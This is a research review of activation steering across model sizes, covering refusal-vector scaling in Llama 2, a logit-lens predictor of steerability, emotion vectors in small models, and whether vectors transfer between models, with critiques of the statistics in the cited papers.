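Researchers have used small models since the field began. Subramani and colleagues made their sentence vectors for GPT-2-small, and Turner and colleagues developed Activation Addition on GPT-2-XL. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 later became a common test model. AxBench, Shukla's test of 950 concepts, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* all use it.

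Most work has still used larger models. Wehner and colleagues counted the models used in papers published before the end of August 2024. Most had between 3 and 10 billion parameters, and nine of the ten most popular had between 7 and 13 billion. Eight of those ten belonged to the Llama family or were derived from it. The count is now old, and it ended only a month after Gemma 2 2B came out.

Only four of the surveyed papers compared how well steering worked in models of different sizes from the same family, and none found a clear relationship. Wehner and colleagues conclude that effectiveness does not appear to depend on scale. Four papers are weak evidence for that, because size could have an effect that varies with the concept or the method. Da Silva and colleagues later studied 36 models covering a wide range of sizes, but they mainly tested whether methods work across families. Small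 models are often used in this research, so they are under-studied only in the sense that few papers make controlled comparisons between sizes.

There are several likely reasons for the gap. The most popular family, Llama 2, has no model with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and Meta did not release Llama models with 1 and 3 billion until September 2024. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single good graphics card, so a researcher who has one gains little from using a smaller model. Many behaviours that interest safety researchers, such as sycophancy, also require a model that can hold a conversation. Comparing models fairly takes a lot of work too, because researchers have to search for the best layer and steering strength for each one.

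### Five answers about size

Studies that do compare sizes have found conflicting results. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that steering grew weaker as model size increased. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that steering reached the same peak in both models tested. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller model usually did better.

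The table also includes evidence from the Pythia models in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the two Gemma models in AxBench, and the adaptive method of Hsu and colleagues.

| Source | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B, 13B and 70B | Two-option questions about refusal, one strength | Weaker effect in larger models |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | Two-option questions, strengths from −10 to 10 | Same peak effect; the 70B model tolerates higher strengths |
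| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7B and 32B | Free text of 256 tokens, vectors added at every layer | 7B better in 8 of 16 settings, 32B in 2 |
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Probability of a one-token answer | Concepts predicted to be steerable rise from 5 to 9 of 23 |
| AxBench | Gemma 2 chat models, 2B and 9B | Free text about a given topic | Difference in means at layer 20 rises from 0.178 to 0.322 out of 2 |
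| Hsu and colleagues | Four models, 1B to 70B | 11 tasks, including translation and code | Adaptive strength beats the best fixed strength in nearly every combination |

Only the last three rows include a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The last row compares methods rather than sizes. It shows that adaptive steering also works well beyond 7 billion parameters, but not whether larger models are easier to steer.

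The Llama 2 result looks like a law because it comes with an equation. Ali and colleagues tried every layer in each model, took the largest effect, and fitted a curve in which x is the number of parameters in billions:

effect = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although the step from 13 to 70 billion is much larger. The equation has three constants fitted to only three models, so the fit is also weak evidence for the shape of the curve. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the equation predicts an effect of 1.66, which is impossible if the effect is a change in probability.

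Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models weaken the vector's effect because more computation follows it. A simpler explanation is that the vector was too weak. Ali and colleagues did not vary the steering strength, and the same multiplier may not have the same effect in every model. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes. The chat models already refused often before steering, which left more room to reduce refusal than to increase it.

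The Llama 3 experiments support the explanation based on steering strength. Hao and colleagues steered the 8B and 70B models towards traits such as openness, honesty and power-seeking, using vectors from a standard set of two-option questions. In the 8B model, the share of answers that matched the trait rose at strengths up to 2 and fell beyond that. In the 70B model, it rose at strengths up to 6. The two curves had similar shapes and the same maximum, but the larger model's curve covered a wider range of strengths. Testing both models only at a strength of 1 would therefore have made the larger one seem harder to steer.

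Hao and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist damage better, but their evidence is mixed. On realistic questions, the 8B model's text lost coherence much faster than the 70B model's as steering strength increased. However, these tests compare the harm done by vectors that didn't work, since steering had no obvious effect on the intended behaviour. On MMLU, the larger model was damaged more. At a strength of 2, with vectors from 89 examples, the 70B model scored 8.4% below its unsteered level, while the 8B model scored 3.7% above its own. With vectors from a single example, the 70B model lost 60.0% and the 8B model lost 30.7%.

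To generate bad answers for training safety classifiers, Deshpande and colleagues steered the two OLMo models towards toxicity, sycophancy, invented facts and answers that contradict a source text. They used a language model to rate whether each answer showed the behaviour, a reward model to rate its coherence, and a third measure for the variety of its vocabulary. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, as AxBench does with its ratings.

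The smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 combinations of behaviour and extraction method, and six showed no clear difference. This is the best evidence that a larger model can be harder to steer in free text, though the researchers limit the claim to OLMo. Steering strength is again hard to compare between models, because the researchers added a vector at every layer and the larger model has more layers, so the same multiplier does not produce the same total change. They also averaged over ten strengths instead of choosing the best one for each model, so the result may partly reflect how well that range suited each model.

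None of these studies chose the best layer and strength for each model under the same limit on damage. Raj's capability budget does that, but Raj applied it only to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Until someone applies it to smaller models, the evidence supports only the claim that the right strength varies by model.

### Predicting which concepts will respond

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, suit size comparisons better than most model families because they were all trained on the same texts in the same order. They are base models, so differences in chat training can't affect the results. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses five of them, three with 1 billion parameters or fewer.

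The paper proposes a score for predicting whether a concept can be steered. It is based on the logit lens. With U for the model's final matrix and h for the activation at layer l, the score for that layer is

A(l) = the share of prompts for which the most probable token in softmax(U · norm(h)) is the right answer

This requires no training and only one run per prompt. Each test concept has two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and about 180 prompts. To steer towards a target answer, the paper takes the difference in means between prompts with that answer and prompts with the other, adds it to the latter, and measures how much the probability of the target answer rises.

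The reasoning behind the score is that the final step from activation to output is nearly linear. With C(h) for the output scores that the logit lens computes from h, adding a vector d gives approximately

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The vector should therefore help if C(d) gives the target token a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, C(d) for the vector for even and odd numbers ranks the target, "odd", below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering with that vector raises the target's probability by only 0.006. C(d) for the vector for continents ranks its target third, and steering raises the probability by 0.198.

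In five models, a concept's highest value of A over all layers predicted its largest steering effect well, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91 across 23 or 24 concepts. These correlations are high partly because many concepts have both a score and an effect near zero. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.50 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, but 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Each of these three correlations was computed from only 9 to 12 concepts, so it is unclear how useful the score is for ranking the more promising concepts in small models.

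The table gives the results for the Pythia family. A concept counts as steerable if its score exceeds 0.1.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Steerable concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of score and effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

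The increase from 5 to 9 is in predicted steerability. The measured effect, in the third row, was as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion. Only the smallest model differed, with less than a third of that effect. The score also depends on whether the model can answer the question. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was between 0 and 0.17 on prompts the model got wrong and between 0.47 and 0.95 on those it got right. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so the number of "steerable" concepts would grow even if steering did not get any easier.

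The test also favours layers close to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the middle layer had almost no effect on any of five broader types of question, but steering at layers 22 to 24 of 26 did have an effect. A vector made from prompts about Paris and London caused the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model to name Paris as the capital of England when applied at layer 13 of 16, but did not change its answer when applied at layer 8. By contrast, Ali and colleagues found that refusal vectors worked best about 40% of the way through Llama 2. Steering towards a particular word can act directly on the output, whereas later layers have to turn a change in behaviour into words.

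The paper interprets the failure at earlier layers as a sign that models encode the concepts there non-linearly. But its own results are evidence against this, because an ordinary linear probe could tell the target prompts from the others with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. The early encoding may be linear but point in a different direction from the one the final matrix reads.

### Emotion vectors below 3 billion parameters

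In April 2026, Jeong, a researcher at the Korean institute DGIST, published two studies of emotion in small models, prompted by the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of making vectors for 20 of the emotions from the Claude study, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the generation method, the model writes ten stories for an emotion, and the vector is the average activation halfway through each story minus the average for neutral stories. In the comprehension method, the model reads three prepared passages, and the activation comes from the last token. Both methods use the middle layer.

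Jeong judged the methods by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different emotions, treating a lower value as better separation. The generation method scored lower in all seven cases where both methods were possible, with values from 0.357 to 0.633, compared with 0.596 to 0.668 for the comprehension method. But a low value can also come from noise, since random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The measure would need a second check, such as whether vectors from one set of stories can be used to detect the same emotions in another.

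The study reports an effect size of −107.5 for the difference between the methods. An effect size of this kind is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, and 0.8 already counts as large. The figure comes from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. Jeong left out one story or one passage at a time and recalculated the average cosine, which gave ten values for generation and three for comprehension:

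(0.337 − 0.653) / 0.003 ≈ −105

The denominator is tiny because any two of the ten values share eight of their ten stories. It measures how much a single story matters, but is a poor guide to how the result would change with new stories, new passages or another model. The reported p-value of 0.007 comes from the same overlapping values. It is the smallest the test can produce with groups of ten and three, since there are 286 ways to choose three values out of thirteen and 2/286 is 0.007. The direction of the difference is credible because it recurs in other models, but its size is not.

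The evidence on layer depth is just as narrow. Separation was best halfway through SmolLM2, with an average cosine of 0.357, and poor a quarter of the way through (0.960) and at the end (0.930). The study concludes from these three layers and one other that the middle layer is best for any architecture.

None of the small models gave opposite emotions opposite vectors. Even "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of at least 0.322, and Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by pleasantness. The arithmetic offers another explanation. The Claude study subtracted the average over all emotions, so its vectors add up to zero. For vectors that add up to zero,

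0 = ‖Σvᵢ‖² = Σ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different vectors. That sum must be negative, so some pairs are certain to point in opposing directions. Subtracting a neutral average gives no such guarantee, because anything that emotional stories share and neutral ones lack remains in every vector. The contrast with Claude may therefore have nothing to do with size.

### Three ways for steering to break down

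Jeong also steered nine models, from GPT-2-small to Llama 3.2 3B, by adding an emotion vector at every layer. An independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. In GPT-2-small, raising the strength of a vector for calm from 0.01 to 0.02 of the activation's length lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Steering thus works in a model with 124 million parameters, as the early GPT-2 experiments had suggested.

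The models differed in how their text deteriorated at higher steering strengths. The study distinguishes "surgical" steering, where the text stays coherent, from "repetitive" collapse into a single word and "explosive" collapse into nonsense. The table gives the perplexity of the steered text at a low and a high strength.

| Model | Strength 0.005 | Strength 0.05 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
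| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 47.5 | 41.4 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 40.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Explosive |

The labels vary by model family rather than size, and chat training doesn't change them. The labels can't be based on perplexity alone, however. The study treats a steep fall in perplexity as a sign of repetition, but perplexity fell more steeply in the Gemma 2 base model than in either Gemma 3 model. GPT-2 also had an advantage because it has 12 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, so adding a vector at every layer disturbs Llama more than twice as many times.

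High strengths also had side effects specific to a model family. At strengths of 0.03 and above, both Qwen models inserted Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as the word for "invade" under the hostile vector. A safety filter that checks only English would miss these words. Jeong saw this only in these two models and for a few emotions.

### A shared arrangement of emotions

The second study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), used one procedure for twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base and a chat version from each of six families. Only three of the families fall below 3 billion. It gave every model the same passages for 21 categories, including "neutral", and this time each vector was the category's average minus the average over all categories.

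Because vectors from models of different widths cannot be compared directly, Jeong compared the relations among the vectors within each model. Jeong calculated the cosine between every two emotions in a model, which gives 210 values, and then the rank correlation between the values of two models. The correlation is high if the same pairs of emotions are similar in both models, even if the models represent those emotions with different directions.

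The correlations between chat models from five families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with the highest between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Correlations between base and chat versions of the same model were even higher, at 0.92 to 0.99, so chat training hardly changed the arrangement. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81, although they behaved differently when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Qwen gave up the right answer in eight of ten conversations, and Llama did so in two.

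The agreement is strong, but it may come partly from the passages. All the models processed the same texts, and passages about fear share words that passages about pride lack. Running the same comparison with fixed word vectors, which ignore context, would show how much of the agreement requires a language model. The contrast between Qwen and Llama is not very surprising, since there is little reason to expect stubbornness about facts to depend on how a model arranges emotions.

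### Distortion by anisotropy and rounding

The exception was the sixth family, Gemma 3 1B. Its chat version had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five families' chat models, and its base version had correlations of only about 0.2 with every other model, including its own chat version. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions whatever the input. The study measures anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between activations for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average was 0.997 for the Gemma 3 base model and 0.491 for the Mistral 7B chat model.

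In the earlier study, the same kind of steering changed the measured emotion by 16 to 49 units in the Llama models and by up to 7,591 in Gemma 3. High anisotropy also explains much of this difference, so such raw numbers can't be compared across models.

One tempting correction does nothing. A researcher might subtract a baseline a from each of a model's 210 cosines and divide by their spread b:

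x′ = (x − a) / b

This doesn't change the order of the values, so the rank correlation stays the same. A correction has to change the activations before the cosines are computed, for example by removing the directions that all activations share. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy with every comparison and distrusting results where it exceeds about 0.95. In the Gemma base model, rounding may also contribute to the problem. The study stored numbers in a 16-bit format, and from about layer 12 of 26 the calculations no longer produced valid numbers. Repeating them in a more robust format would separate the effect of rounding from that of anisotropy.

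Anisotropy fell with size across the twelve models, with a rank correlation of −0.82. Jeong describes this as emotion representations maturing as models grow. But the twelve models come from only six families, which differ in much more than size. The two Llama generations are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Between 3 and 8 billion parameters, their anisotropy barely changed, going from 0.649 to 0.642 in the base models and from 0.627 to 0.680 in the chat models.

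The study's other measure of maturity, the spread among a model's 210 cosines, contradicts the interpretation. The study treats a wide spread as evidence that a model distinguishes emotions well, but the supposedly immature Gemma base model has the widest spread, at 0.333, and Mistral 7B has the narrowest, at about 0.095.

Precision also affected the comparison of extraction methods. Because of limited memory, the earlier study had rounded the weights of its two largest models to 8 bits. Jeong repeated the generation method on both at 16 bits and compared the arrangements of emotions:

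| What differs | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories, both at 16 bits | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Two ways of writing stories, both at 16 bits | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Writing stories at 16 or 8 bits | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading passages at 16 bits or writing stories at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The second row, the most worrying, compares two procedures that both count as generation-based extraction but differ in eight settings, including the number of stories, the layer and the token. The resulting arrangements have almost nothing in common. Two papers could thus report the same method and model but get unrelated vectors.

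The apparent rearrangement of a model's emotions in the third row may come partly from differences in the stories used to compute the vectors, and not only from rounding the weights, because a small rounding error can change one word of a story and then everything after it. In Mistral, changing both the method and the precision left more agreement (0.409) than changing either one alone (0.091 and 0.215), although separate distortions should add up rather than cancel. Repeated runs at the same precision with new stories would be needed to tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation.

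The second study withdraws or weakens several conclusions of the first, though Jeong calls it an extension and not a correction. It limits the advantage of generation to one configuration. It places the best layer between 35% and 58% of the way through the model, depending mostly on the model family, and no longer always in the middle. The Gemma 3 models were both labelled "repetitive" in the first study, but in the second the base version was "explosive" and the chat version "surgical". The paper does not discuss this change, though it implies that the labels depend on the experimental procedure at least as much as on the model.

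### From small models to large ones

If vectors transferred between sizes, researchers could develop them with less compute on a small model and use them in a large one. They can't simply copy the numbers, because activations differ in width: 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. Equal width would not be enough either, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates for the same things. Rimsky and colleagues could move vectors from the Llama 2 base model to the chat model only because the chat model is a further-trained version of the base model.

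A researcher could instead learn a translation. One would run both models on the same texts and look for the matrix M that minimises

‖M · a(small model) − a(large model)‖²

averaged over the texts, and then steer the large model with Mv. For Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, M has about 6.3 million entries, so it needs a large set of varied texts. The similar arrangement of emotions across families makes such a translation plausible, at least for emotions. Jeong points out that it would be necessary but did not try it. Success in predicting activations would also not guarantee success in steering, since directions that read a concept well often steer poorly.

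The evidence is better that researchers can use small models to identify which concepts are worth trying. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, scores from Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted how strongly the same concepts would respond in Llama 3.1 8B (rank correlation 0.85) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.88). Scores from Gemma 2 2B did about as well, but the correlation for other pairs of models was as low as 0.64. This method takes little compute and can rule out concepts that are unlikely to work, but the tests cover only one-token answers, and researchers still have to compute the vector in the large model.

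The relative depth of the best layer may carry over between models in the same family. In the emotion study, the best layer was 39% of the way through Llama 3.2 3B and 37.5% through Llama 3.1 8B. Steering strength does not carry over reliably. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still responded to increases at three times the strength at which the 8-billion-parameter model had begun to fail.
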